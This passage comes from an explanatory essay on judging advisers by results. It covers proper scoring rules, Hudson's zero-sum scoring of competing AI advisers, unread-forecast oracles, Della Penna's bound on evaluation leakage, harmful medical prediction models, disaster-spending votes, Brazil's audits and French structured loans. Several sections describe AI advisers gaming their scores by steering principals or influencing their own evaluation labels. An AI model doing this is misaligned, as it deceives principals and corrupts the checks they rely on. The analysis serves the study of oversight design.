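Hudson explains the difficulty with an example that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance, and the principal picks whichever looks better. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened, so scores closer to zero are better. If the adviser is honest, the principal chooses plan A and the adviser expects a score of −0.69. If it instead claims that plan A has a 20% chance, the principal chooses plan B and the adviser expects −0.56, because plan B's result is easier to predict. Because nobody tries plan A, the false forecast is never tested,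 and the only forecast the principal can check is accurate.

Likewise, New Orleans never built the gates on the London Avenue Canal, so anyone who had exaggerated their faults would have run little risk of being found out.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can prevent such manipulation if the principal always chooses the option that looks best and the rule treats all outcomes alike. The principal could pay the adviser more for better outcomes, but it would have to state how much it values every possible outcome. Hudson notes that this can still fail if the outcome changes what the principal wants or the principal's ability to report honestly.

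### A medical model that does harm and stays accurate

Hospitals use prediction models to decide whom to treat, and they generally judge the models by their accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, so its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But radiotherapy helped those patients, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it, and the hospital now gives it only to patients it does not help.

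Suppose there are 100 patients, half with each kind of tumour. When the hospital treated everyone, 30 of the 50 patients with slow-growing tumours survived six months, as did 20 of the 50 with fast-growing ones. Without radiotherapy, only 10 of those with fast-growing tumours survive. Doctors often measure a model's accuracy by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. Withholding radiotherapy causes ten more deaths but raises the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.71, because the wider gap in survival between the two groups makes tumour type a better predictor of who survives.

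A rise in AUC is not always a bad sign, though. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means when a model divides patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Whom the hospital now treats | It used to treat everyone | It used to treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the better outlook | Higher AUC means harm, lower AUC means benefit | Higher AUC means benefit, lower AUC means harm |
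| Patients with the worse outlook | Higher AUC means benefit, lower AUC means harm | Higher AUC means harm, lower AUC means benefit |

If a hospital gives an effective drug to patients whom a model flags as high-risk, those patients may do almost as well as everyone else. The model then looks worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and if the hospital judges it only by its AUC, it might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

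A calibration check would at least have shown that something had changed, because the radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. But a model that improved survival would lose its calibration too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in the simple setting they study, that a model can be calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if it has made no difference to patients' outcomes.

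They criticise American and European drug regulators for focusing mostly on predictive performance in their guidance on monitoring such software. They think the best test is to give the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, and compare how the two groups' patients fare. Comparing patients before and after the model's introduction is easier, but other policies may have changed at the same time.

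Without such a comparison, an error can last a long time. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts a less than 10% chance of survival for patients who have had stem-cell transplants. Doctors therefore stop offering these patients ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of them, doctors will not find out, because none of these patients receives it.

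Even a forecast that doesn't change the outcome can keep doctors from learning whether it was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes forecasts that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If a forecast leads doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, they cannot tell that death from one that treatment would have prevented. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and learning more from patients whom doctors treated despite a forecast of a poor outcome. That leaves less data, and these patients may differ from the others in ways the records do not show.

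### Random choices, unread forecasts and rival advisers

The most direct way to test neglected options is to try them occasionally. Hudson reports that Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a principal can get accurate forecasts for every option by choosing at random, with some chance of picking each one. The usual method is to divide the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If the principal picks plan B 1% of the time, its score is multiplied by 100 when it is picked. On average, each option then counts equally whatever the adviser says, so the adviser gains nothing by steering the choice.

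The drawback is that the principal must sometimes do things it believes are bad. A tax office might be willing to choose at random between two reminder letters, but no government would build a floodwall it expected to fail just to check a forecast. Making bad choices rarer doesn't solve the problem, because the scores become more extreme and an AI system needs more training data to learn from them. A milder version sometimes works. For advice about research grants, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) suggests funding the recommended project and another chosen at random, and rewarding the adviser for how much better its choice does.

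Armstrong and O'Rourke's main proposal is to score only forecasts that nobody has read. Usually the principal reads the forecast and the AI system gets no reward. Occasionally, at random, an automatic process hides the forecast, waits to see what happens and rewards the system for its accuracy. The reward is therefore

R = I × S

where S is the score under a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the forecast stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The system does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer, and it gains nothing from influencing readers.

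To show the loss in accuracy, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, each company made a fixed profit. If the public saw it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its public forecasts remained wrong. If a company would have made 6 with no public forecast, the network forecast 6. When that forecast was public, the company made 7.8, whereas a public forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

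That inaccuracy is acceptable when the principal wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prevent themselves from coming true. The inaccuracy is more of a problem when the principal is choosing between policies, because the forecast describes a world in which nobody had the advice. The method also needs a result that an automatic process can measure. Learning whether a treatment works still requires someone to give it in the hidden cases. If the result takes 20 years, the reward does too, and only the few forecasts that stayed hidden receive one.

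Hudson's own solution is to have advisers compete. Each adviser receives its ordinary score minus the average score of the others, so the advisers' final scores always add up to zero. In the example with two plans, suppose the principal believes the more favourable forecast for each plan. If one adviser falsely gives plan A a 20% chance and its rival honestly says 50%, the principal still picks plan A. The liar's ordinary score averages −0.92 and the rival's −0.69, so their final scores average about −0.22 and +0.22. An adviser also gains nothing by steering the principal towards a more predictable plan, because that makes forecasting easier for the rival too.

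Hudson proves that under zero-sum scoring, when no adviser can do better by changing its own forecasts, the principal chooses its preferred option and the forecasts for that option are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules guarantee this. Hudson also trained models in an artificial setting with eight options and eight outcomes. Under ordinary training that rewarded steering, the models became very accurate about whichever option the principal chose but less accurate about the options overall, and the principal's benefit stopped rising. Zero-sum training avoided these problems and reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

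The proofs assume that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Rivals who share a mistaken belief get equal scores, so competition does not expose their error. This is a concern if a government's second adviser is a copy of its first. Competition also gives advisers only a weak reason to be accurate about options the principal does not choose. The principal can strengthen that reason by sometimes choosing at random, and with several advisers it can at least limit the random choice to options it would be willing to take.

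### Keeping advisers away from their own evaluation labels

These scoring methods assume that someone correctly records what happened. This record, called the *evaluation label*, is the score or verdict of success or failure that the principal uses to judge the adviser. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) argues that an adviser's advice may shape the decision but should not shape that adviser's evaluation label.

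In Della Penna's example, an organisation wants to move an important computer system and asks several providers for proposals. If one language model reads the proposals, chooses a provider, later decides whether the work succeeded, and sets the payment, the winner's persuasive writing might influence the verdict on its own work. The organisation can instead turn each proposal into an official record of claims and predictions, and use all of these records to choose. It then judges each provider on evidence from outside that provider's own report, such as hidden tests, records of how the system ran, or a later audit. Using two separate model calls to choose and to evaluate is not enough if the evaluating call also reads the provider's own summary.

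Some influence usually remains, and Della Penna works out how much is tolerable using four quantities:

- γ, the *truthful margin*, is the smallest amount by which an adviser expects honest advice to pay better than dishonest advice when the label is clean, meaning that, once the decision is made, the adviser's report has no further influence on the label.
- D, the *outside interest*, is the most that the adviser could gain, apart from this pay, by steering the decision. A provider that wants to win the contract has such an interest.
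- L, the *label sensitivity*, measures how strongly pay depends on the label. If pay ranges from 0 to 1, L is at most 1.
- ε, the *leakage*, is the largest difference that the actual evaluation can make to the chance of any verdict, compared with a clean one, for the same decision.

Honest advice is then the adviser's best choice, provided the other advisers are honest too, whenever

γ > D + 2Lε

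Leakage can lower the pay for honest advice by up to Lε and raise the pay for dishonest advice by up to Lε, so it can reduce the margin between them by up to 2Lε. The remaining margin must still be larger than the outside interest.

Della Penna shows that this limit is exact by constructing a case that reaches it. An adviser calls "success" or "failure" and scores 1 if the label agrees. A clean evaluation would record each label half the time, so neither call has an advantage. If the evaluator is biased towards success by ε whatever the adviser says, a call of success matches the label with probability 0.5 + ε and a call of failure with probability 0.5 − ε, a difference of 2ε. If the evaluator has this bias only after the adviser calls success, the difference is ε. Della Penna's measure therefore includes both the influence of the adviser's report and any fixed bias the adviser can exploit.

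Suppose γ = 0.3, D = 0.1 and L = 1. Multiplying the adviser's pay by ten multiplies γ and L by ten but leaves D unchanged.

| Leakage | Ordinary stakes | Tenfold stakes |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 0.3 is more than 0.2: honesty secured | 3 is more than 1.1: honesty secured |
| ε = 0.12 | 0.3 is less than 0.34: not secured | 3 is more than 2.5: honesty secured |
| ε = 0.2 | 0.3 is less than 0.5: not secured | 3 is less than 4.1: not secured |

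With a leakage of 0.12, raising pay by a little over two-thirds would be enough. At 0.15 or above, no increase helps, because leakage uses up the whole margin and both grow at the same rate as pay rises. Higher pay can outweigh an adviser's wish to win a contract, provided the contract does not grow as well, but it cannot overcome the adviser's influence over the evaluator. An adviser that fails the test may still tell the truth, but the principal has no guarantee that it will. Leakage can easily be much larger than these values. In the earlier example of filtering, an adviser that fails 40% of the time and gets 80% of its failures recorded as successes has a leakage of 0.32.

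Late results have the same effect as a smaller reward if the adviser enjoys its outside gain at once but may not be around to collect its reward. Honesty is then secure only if the adviser expects to receive more than a third of the reward, even with no leakage. With a leakage of 0.05, it must expect more than half, so delay and leakage make each other worse.

Random audits can help in cases where money can't. If the principal uses a clean evaluation in a fraction a of cases, leakage falls from ε to (1 − a)ε. With the numbers above and ε = 0.12, auditing just over one case in six is enough. With ε = 0.2, the principal has to audit more than half of cases, or more than 27.5% if it also raises the stakes tenfold. The adviser must not be able to predict or influence which cases the principal will audit, or it can be dishonest in the unaudited ones.

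To estimate leakage, the principal can keep the decision fixed, change or remove the adviser's report, and see how the verdicts change. This can reveal leakage, but Della Penna points out that it cannot realistically prove that leakage is small, because the principal can't test every possible report. An upper limit has to come from the design of the evaluation. One option is *differential privacy*, which adds randomness so that changing the report can multiply the chance of any verdict by at most a set factor. A factor of about 1.105 keeps leakage below 0.096, just inside the limit of 0.1 for ordinary stakes in the example. But the randomness also makes the verdicts less informative, which reduces γ.

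An organisation that never designed a clean evaluation can still construct one for comparison by rerunning its usual evaluation with a substitute for the adviser's report. The substitute is drawn at random by a method fixed in advance. Della Penna proves that the leakage measured this way is at most twice the leakage measured with the best possible comparison.

A separate label for each adviser also matters when many advisers report on the same fact. Suppose that 21 advisers are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, and that each is paid between 0 and 1. If their pay depends only on the joint decision and its outcome, one report rarely changes the decision, and by Della Penna's formula honesty raises each adviser's expected pay by at most about 0.03. If each adviser is instead paid for agreeing with the majority of the others, honesty raises it by about 0.37. This works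 only if the others are honest and don't all make the same mistakes.

### What the leakage condition assumes

The condition does not create the truthful margin γ. If the principal follows the advice and sees only the result of the option it chose, ordinary scoring may not reward honesty, even with a perfectly clean label. The principal then needs something like random choice or competing advisers to produce a margin, and can use the condition to calculate how much leakage that margin can withstand. Della Penna proposes experiments to measure these quantities, such as gradually revealing an adviser's report to its evaluator and tracking how the reward for honesty changes.

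A result can be recorded accurately and still be a poor standard to judge by. If a city judges its flood engineers only by whether they finish on time, an honest adviser will help them finish on time, regardless of whether the walls later hold.

Excluding an adviser's report from the label used to judge it does little good if the company that supplies the adviser also supplies several of the others. Using one conversation with an AI model to advise and another to judge does not make the two independent, especially as AI judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves.

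For governments, the hardest assumption to meet is probably that an adviser can influence the recorded result it is judged on only through its report and the decision that follows. An AI system that also maintains the database, drafts the auditors' briefing or runs the tests can influence that result in other ways. A test that changes only the system's report would miss these other influences.

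## What elections and audits show about punishing bad results

Elections affect advisers only indirectly, through the politicians who act on their advice. They are still useful for studying checks made after results are known, because thousands of places vote on the same day after experiencing different policies and different luck.

### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

Preparing for disasters is a hard thing to get credit for, since the benefit is damage that never happens. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American presidents gain votes from it. They took the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties, and matched them with each county's disaster damage and federal disaster spending over the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had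 lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and planning for earthquakes. In simplified form, their main equation was

vote = county + year + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote

where *vote* is the share won by the president's party, and damage and the two kinds of spending are logarithms of the amount per person. The county and year terms remove lasting differences between counties and national swings. So b and c show whether the president's party did better than usual in a county after unusually high spending there.

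Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Counties that had supported the president more strongly got more relief. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the previous vote, but if presidents sent money to places where their support was already growing, the estimate would overstate the effect of relief.

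They also estimated the value of preparedness spending. A 1% rise in spending over the previous two election cycles was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage in the current one. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of spending prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. The protection lasts into later cycles but decays. With 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, each cycle's saving is worth about two-thirds of the previous one's, and the total comes to about $15 for each dollar spent.

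Given its standard error, the single-cycle figure could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, and the next dollar would probably save less because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. Even so, preparedness looks like a good investment that won presidents no votes. Federal budgets shifted towards relief, which did win votes. Between the 1988 and 2004 elections, relief spending rose from 11 cents to 59 cents per dollar of damage. Preparedness spending, excluding grants to fire departments, fell from 28 cents to 1 cent per dollar of relief, partly because the government had turned its attention to terrorism.

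Voters may ignore projects that prevent damage because the benefits arrive when another president is in office. Healy and Malhotra therefore looked separately at projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which prevented about as much damage per dollar as the rest. Voters did not reward those either. But a levee finished within a term prevents damage only when the water rises, so its benefits may still come under a later president.

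Larger projects earned no more votes than small ones, which suggests that voters were not just overlooking the small ones, although Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage. More clearly, voters rewarded relief only when it went to individuals. Money for clearing debris and other shared needs had no detectable effect. Someone who receives a cheque can see the result and knows where it came from. This meets two of the conditions for an ex post check, observation and attribution, but preparedness almost never takes the form of a cheque.

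Even a catastrophe may not hold people's attention for long. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents told pollsters that repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls should be one of the top two priorities in rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. Comparing the two polls exaggerates the fall, because the first counted people's top two priorities and the second counted only their top concern.

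### What voters say they want

When asked directly, most people say they favour disaster prevention over relief, contrary to Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that voters care about relief and not prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. The survey also described governors seeking re-election who had or had not raised spending on prevention or on relief, and explained that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending.

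Respondents might have said they favored prevention because that answer sounds responsible. To check, Gilens and colleagues asked them, before the survey mentioned prevention, what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention, nearly as many as the 33% who mentioned relief. Support for prevention also persisted after respondents were given a list of arguments for relief, and a second survey in 2023, when Covid was no longer prominent, gave similar results.

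Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, found somewhat less enthusiasm for disaster preparedness. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, while the federal government was spending about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness. Respondents who first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $5 million more. Having lived through a disaster made no detectable difference. That may be because a flood shows people the damage but not how much of it a better levee would have prevented.

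The survey results and the election results can both be right. Voters in an election act on what they happen to know, and they may know nothing about a flood-control grant. Survey respondents are told what the governor did before they react, so their answers don't depend on having noticed it themselves. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters do value prevention but seldom hear about it. Politicians may make this worse, because a legislator who believes that constituents care more about relief has little reason to publicise a new levee. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed this, and the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on the same research, adds that legislators were more willing to spend on relief.

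There is also some evidence from real votes. Gilens and colleagues found 11 referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures asked voters at a general election to approve measures solely about preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of legislature-proposed referendums on all subjects over a similar period. The sample is small, and legislatures sometimes chose to ask just after a disaster. More importantly, a referendum comes before the money is spent. It shows that people will pay for a levee, but not that they will remember years later who was responsible for building it well or badly.

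### Brazil's random audits

If voters do not hear about results, an independent body can tell them. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each town to examine the accounts, inspect building works and hear complaints from residents. It then put a summary online and sent it to the media. Prosecutors and the town's legislature received the full report.

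Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), studied 373 towns whose mayors could stand again in October 2004. The government released its audit findings on 205 of these towns before the election and on the other 168 afterwards. Because a lottery decided the order, the later group shows how mayors with similar records did when voters had not seen an audit.

Re-election rates were on average only 3.6 percentage points lower where the audit came out before the election, a difference that could easily be chance. But that average combines audits that brought good news with audits that brought bad news, and their effects would tend to cancel out. When reports came out before the election, about 53% of mayors with no reported corruption won another term, compared with about 20% of those with three reported violations. When reports came out after the election, the rate stayed close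 to 40% whatever the auditors found. Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate is that a report of two violations cut a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, and a report of three by almost 14.

Local radio made both kinds of news matter more. In towns with one station, two reported violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a clean report raised it by 17 points in towns with local radio. The lottery did not decide which towns had radio, so other differences between towns might explain some of this, although the pattern held when Ferraz and Finan allowed for education, urbanisation and political competition.

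The estimates are not very precise. The preferred estimate leaves out eleven towns with more than five violations and is still statistically significant only at the 10% level. When all 373 towns are fitted with a straight line, the effect of each extra violation is about half as large and could be due to chance. A curve fits the full data better and gives a statistically significant loss of nearly 18 points at three violations.

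By design, these audits met most of the conditions that preparedness spending fails to meet. The findings came out before the election, they documented what the town government had done, and the auditors did not work for the mayor. It was still unclear whether voters would hear about the findings and act on them. Fraud is also easier to judge than most policy advice, because a fake receipt is evidence by itself, and nobody has to wait for a storm or work out what would have happened otherwise.

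### Courts, officials and honest mistakes

The lottery had picked some towns more than once, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare towns on a repeat audit with towns on their first. The towns with an earlier audit had about 8% less corruption. An audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction, 20% more likely.

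The law seems to have contributed more than voters to the fall in corruption. Avis and colleagues built a model of how mayors weigh the gains from corruption against the risks of losing office and of prosecution, and fitted it to the data. In the model, mayors' fear of legal action accounts for 72% of the fall. That share depends on the model's assumptions, although the rise in legal action supports it. Mayors also appear to have learned from audits of other towns. In towns with an AM radio station, each additional audited neighbouring town was associated with a 7.5% reduction in corruption.

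Earlier audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, meaning irregularities that reflect poor administration and not corruption. The estimate gives no sign of a fall in mismanagement, but it is too imprecise to rule out one as large as the fall in corruption. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to discipline advisers, because bad advice usually resembles mismanagement more than theft. An engineer who underestimates a storm has broken no law, so the threat of legal punishment, which accounted for most of the fall in corruption in Brazil, would not apply.

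*How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, by Ferrali and Kim, found that unelected senior officials in the audited towns stayed in office even when auditors uncovered strong evidence of corruption. A mayor may lose an election over an audit while the officials who ran the programmes keep their jobs. In that case, the result has arrived in time and an independent body has judged it, but the people closest to the decision face no consequences.

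### When informing voters changes nothing

Charities and aid donors often pay for campaigns that tell voters how their politicians have performed. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) tested such campaigns in Metaketa I, a project in which independent teams planned seven randomised trials in six countries and completed six. The teams coordinated their designs and registered in advance how they would combine the results, because they worried that earlier research was hard to compare and that journals preferred striking results. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* reports no overall evidence that typical non-partisan campaigns affect how people vote. Some subgroup results suggested conditions in which a campaign might work better, but those comparisons were exploratory.

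*Norms versus Action* (Boas, Hidalgo and Melo, 2019) describes one of the trials, which took place in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco. Brazilians who read about a hypothetical mayor whose accounts auditors had rejected said they would punish that mayor. When voters in Pernambuco learned the same thing about their real mayor, their votes did not noticeably change. This also bears on the disagreement about disaster spending, because people in the American survey may have judged hypothetical governors more strictly than voters would judge a real one.

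The federal audits seemed to matter when these campaigns did not, perhaps because the audits were much more public. Radio stations could discuss them, and rival candidates could campaign on them. In the small city of Viçosa, the challenger distributed pamphlets about the mayor's audit, showed the findings on a large screen downtown, and won by 200 votes. A leaflet from a neutral organisation reaches one household, whose members may not know whether anyone else has read it or cares. Another possible explanation is that the 2008 estimates were too high, since they come from one election and are only marginally significant. In the Metaketa trials, which are the most direct test of the observation condition, the researchers themselves gave voters the information before they voted, but this was not enough to make them punish bad results.

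### Blame for things nobody controlled

Voters can also blame the wrong person for a bad result. In *Blind Retrospection* (2004), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that voters routinely punish leaders for misfortunes that no leader could have prevented. Their best-known example comes from July 1916, when sharks killed four people in New Jersey. They estimated that the attacks lowered President Woodrow Wilson's vote in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that November. They also found that droughts and floods reduced the vote for the president's party.

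In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined Achen and Bartels's finding that shark attacks in New Jersey hurt the president's party in the 1916 election. Using data on every fatal shark attack in US history and county election returns from 1872 to 2012, they found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect became smaller and weaker when they changed details of the statistical method, and a similar result for beach towns shrank once they corrected for changes in town boundaries. They also ran the original analysis on elections with no shark attacks, and it produced apparent effects often enough that the 1916 finding could well be a coincidence. Achen and Bartels stood by their result, replying that Fowler and Hall had given too little attention to the politics of particular places and years.

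Fowler and Hall have the better case on sharks, because neighbouring counties in one state tend to swing together for many reasons, and those reasons cannot be separated from the attacks using a single election. The remaining evidence comes from droughts and floods, which have happened in many places and years. Healy and Malhotra were able to separate damage from the government's response to it, and found only a small and statistically insignificant loss of votes from the damage itself. The estimated loss roughly doubled when they counted only damage from the year before the election.

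Even if voters turn against a president after a flood, they may not be confusing luck with performance. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg make this point formally in *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018). Governments don't cause hurricanes, but a hurricane can reveal whether the government prepared for one, so a sensible voter may well think less of it afterwards. Voters who assign blame accurately would punish a government more where preparation had been poor than where it had been good. An overall fall in votes after disasters cannot show whether voters make that distinction.

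### The last year counts most

Studies of American presidential elections have repeatedly found that economic growth in the election year affects the vote far more than growth earlier in the term. Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz used surveys and experiments to find out why in *Substituting the End for the Whole* (2014). They found that voters want to judge a president on the whole term, but few know how much the economy has grown over four years, so they substitute the recent past, which comes to mind more easily. People who were given the cumulative growth figure did not put extra weight on the final year.

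Timing can therefore weaken a check even when results arrive before the deadline. Results from the first year of a term arrive before the next election, but voters give them less weight than they intend to. Disaster relief may be an exception, since Healy and Malhotra found about the same effect whether they counted one year of spending or three.

The simple remedy that worked in the experiments was to add up the whole record and show it to the people judging it. A legislature reviewing an agency could do the same with ten years of the agency's recommendations, so that it doesn't judge the agency only by its latest success or embarrassment. But a summary can't include harm that hasn't happened yet, so a government that can control the timing has a reason to delay the harm until after the vote.

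## Decisions whose costs were timed to appear after the next election

In the 2000s, French local governments could postpone borrowing costs by taking out a *structured loan* from a bank. These loans often ran for 15 to 30 years, with a low guaranteed interest rate for the first two to seven years and then a rate that depended on a financial index, such as an exchange rate. In *The Political Economy of Financial Innovation*, Pérignon and Vallée (2016) examined whether politicians were using the loans to push costs past the next election, based on more than 2,700 public bodies that took them out.

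### How the loans moved costs into the future

One of their examples is a 15-year loan that charges 2% for the first three years. For the other twelve years, the rate is

2% + the larger of zero and (1 − USDCHF)/USDCHF

where USDCHF is the number of Swiss francs that a US dollar buys. As long as a dollar buys at least one franc, the borrower keeps paying 2%. In July 2011 a dollar bought only 0.80 francs. The second part of the formula was then 0.20/0.80, or 25%, which made the rate 27%.

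The table compares this loan with an ordinary one at an illustrative 4% interest, on a debt of 100 repaid at the end. The exchange rate is assumed to stay the same from the fourth year on.

| | Interest in years 1–3 | Interest in years 4–15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loan at 4% | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Structured loan, dollar at 1 franc or more | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Structured loan, dollar at 0.95 francs | 6 | 87 | 93 |
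| Structured loan, dollar at 0.90 francs | 6 | 157 | 163 |
| Structured loan, dollar at 0.80 francs | 6 | 324 | 330 |

For the first three years, the structured loan costs half as much as the ordinary one, whatever the exchange rate. Over the full 15 years, it is cheaper only if the dollar stays above about 0.976 francs. One real contract that Pérignon and Vallée reproduce included a graph, signed by both sides, showing that the interest rate could rise above 30%. The loan might still have looked safe, because a dollar bought 1.44 francs at signing and had never bought fewer than 1.1285.

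The borrower was in effect selling the bank insurance against a fall in the dollar. It received the premium as lower interest in the early years, and might have to pay more later if the dollar fell. A longer loan or a more volatile index made the insurance more valuable, so the bank could offer a lower rate at the start.

French accounting rules made this attractive. Local governments may not borrow to cover their running costs, which include interest, so a lower rate helped a council balance its budget without raising taxes or cutting services. Councils did not have to disclose which of their loans were structured, and the accounts recorded only the interest paid that year, so a cost that began in the fourth year did not appear in the accounts until then.

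A low interest rate could easily mislead anyone checking a council's finances. In autumn 2007 Saint-Étienne, an indebted former industrial city, was paying an average of 2.76% on its debt, when fixed rates were around 4.5%, according to *Les produits financiers à risque souscrits par les acteurs publics locaux* (Bartolone and Gorges, 2011), the report of a National Assembly inquiry. Maurice Vincent, then in opposition and later mayor, told the inquiry that his side had monitored the total debt and the interest rate. The rate was low because of risky loans that the opposition did not know about. Credit rating agencies also treated a low cost of debt as a sign of good management.

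### Who borrowed, and when

Pérignon and Vallée used two sets of records. The first, from a consulting firm, showed the complete debts of 293 of the largest local governments at the end of 2007, without naming them. Of these, 72% had structured loans, which made up a fifth of their debt on average. The second set covered loans that Dexia, the bank with more than 70% of the market, made to 2,741 public bodies between 2000 and 2009. The newspaper *Libération* had published these records after a leak. They included names and dates, so Pérignon and Vallée could match the loans with election results, accounts and mayors' occupations.

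The local governments with the most debt per inhabitant had the most to gain from a low early rate, and those in the top quarter were more than twice as likely to use structured loans as those in the bottom quarter. But badly run councils could be more likely both to pile up debt and to sign bad contracts. Pérignon and Vallée therefore used floods as an *instrument*, meaning something that changes debt but should affect the use of structured loans only through debt. Floods damage roads and public buildings, and flooded municipalities had more debt. Those with more debt for this reason were also more likely to take out structured loans.

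The result is less certain for the riskiest loans. If the analysis does not control for county, the estimate for these loans falls by more than three-quarters and could be due to chance. A flood might also affect borrowing directly, since a town that must rebuild a school immediately may want low payments now even if it had little debt before.

Among 571 municipalities with more than 9,000 inhabitants, politicians in politically contested ones were also about 8% more likely to use structured loans than politicians in those where one party had governed for over 12 years.

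To study timing, Pérignon and Vallée compared bodies that faced an election in March 2008 with bodies that did not. Municipalities, associations of municipalities and counties all faced one. Regions voted in 2004 and 2010, while public hospitals and social housing bodies had no elections. In simplified form, the comparison was

chance of a new structured loan = body + quarter + β × (body faces the 2008 election, and the quarter is before it)

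The first two terms control for lasting differences between borrowers and for market-wide changes, so β shows whether the bodies facing an election borrowed unusually often before it. These bodies were about 10% more likely to take out a structured loan before the election than after it. When Pérignon and Vallée replaced them with a random group of the same size, the effect disappeared.

This is good evidence that the election affected borrowing, because hospitals dealt with the same banks and went through the same crisis. But Dexia's records contain only structured loans, so they cannot show whether councils also took out more ordinary loans before the election, perhaps to finish building projects in time. Daniele, Sartre and Vertier (2018), in *Toxic Loans and the Entry of Extreme Candidates*, found no clear electoral cycle in the average size of these structured loans, and think strategic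 behaviour played a limited role.

Some of the claims about timing are anecdotal. Pérignon and Vallée mention that banks often set the guaranteed period to last for the rest of a mayor's term, but they do not count how many contracts did so. A direct test would compare the end of each guaranteed period with the date of the next election. Newly elected politicians also told the inquiry that their predecessors had signed large loans in their last days in office, sometimes between the two rounds of voting.

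### Whether the loans won votes, and who paid later

A simple comparison does not suggest that the loans helped anyone win. In 2008 the governing party was no more likely to keep control of a municipality that had used the loans than one that had not, and local taxes had risen by about €14 more per inhabitant in municipalities that had used them.

Pérignon and Vallée think this is misleading because councils in trouble were more likely to take the loans, and would have raised taxes and lost votes anyway. They used distance to the nearest Dexia branch as a second instrument, since municipalities closer to a branch borrowed more. On this analysis, the loans made the same party more likely to win again and reduced the rise in taxes between 2002 and 2007 by about €55 per inhabitant. The tax estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

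Both estimated effects rely on distance to a Dexia branch as the instrument. Daniele and colleagues point out that Dexia's 24 branches were mostly in regional capitals, so this distance may partly measure distance to a big city, where politics could have changed for other reasons. Pérignon and Vallée adjusted for population and looked at changes in taxes and in the governing party, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. The evidence that the loans helped politicians win elections is therefore weaker than the evidence that politicians used them more when an election was near or hard to win.

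It is also unclear how councils used the early savings. Several officials told the inquiry that they had needed the money to build things. But *Financial Innovation And Local Governments Investment* (Fajeau, Ligonnière and Mayol, 2025) followed 35,000 municipalities from 2000 to 2018 and found that structured loans made no difference to investment before the crisis. That would fit with councils using the savings to keep taxes down or pay running costs. Saint-Étienne's running costs, for example, rose by €17 million, or 14%, between 2004 and 2008.

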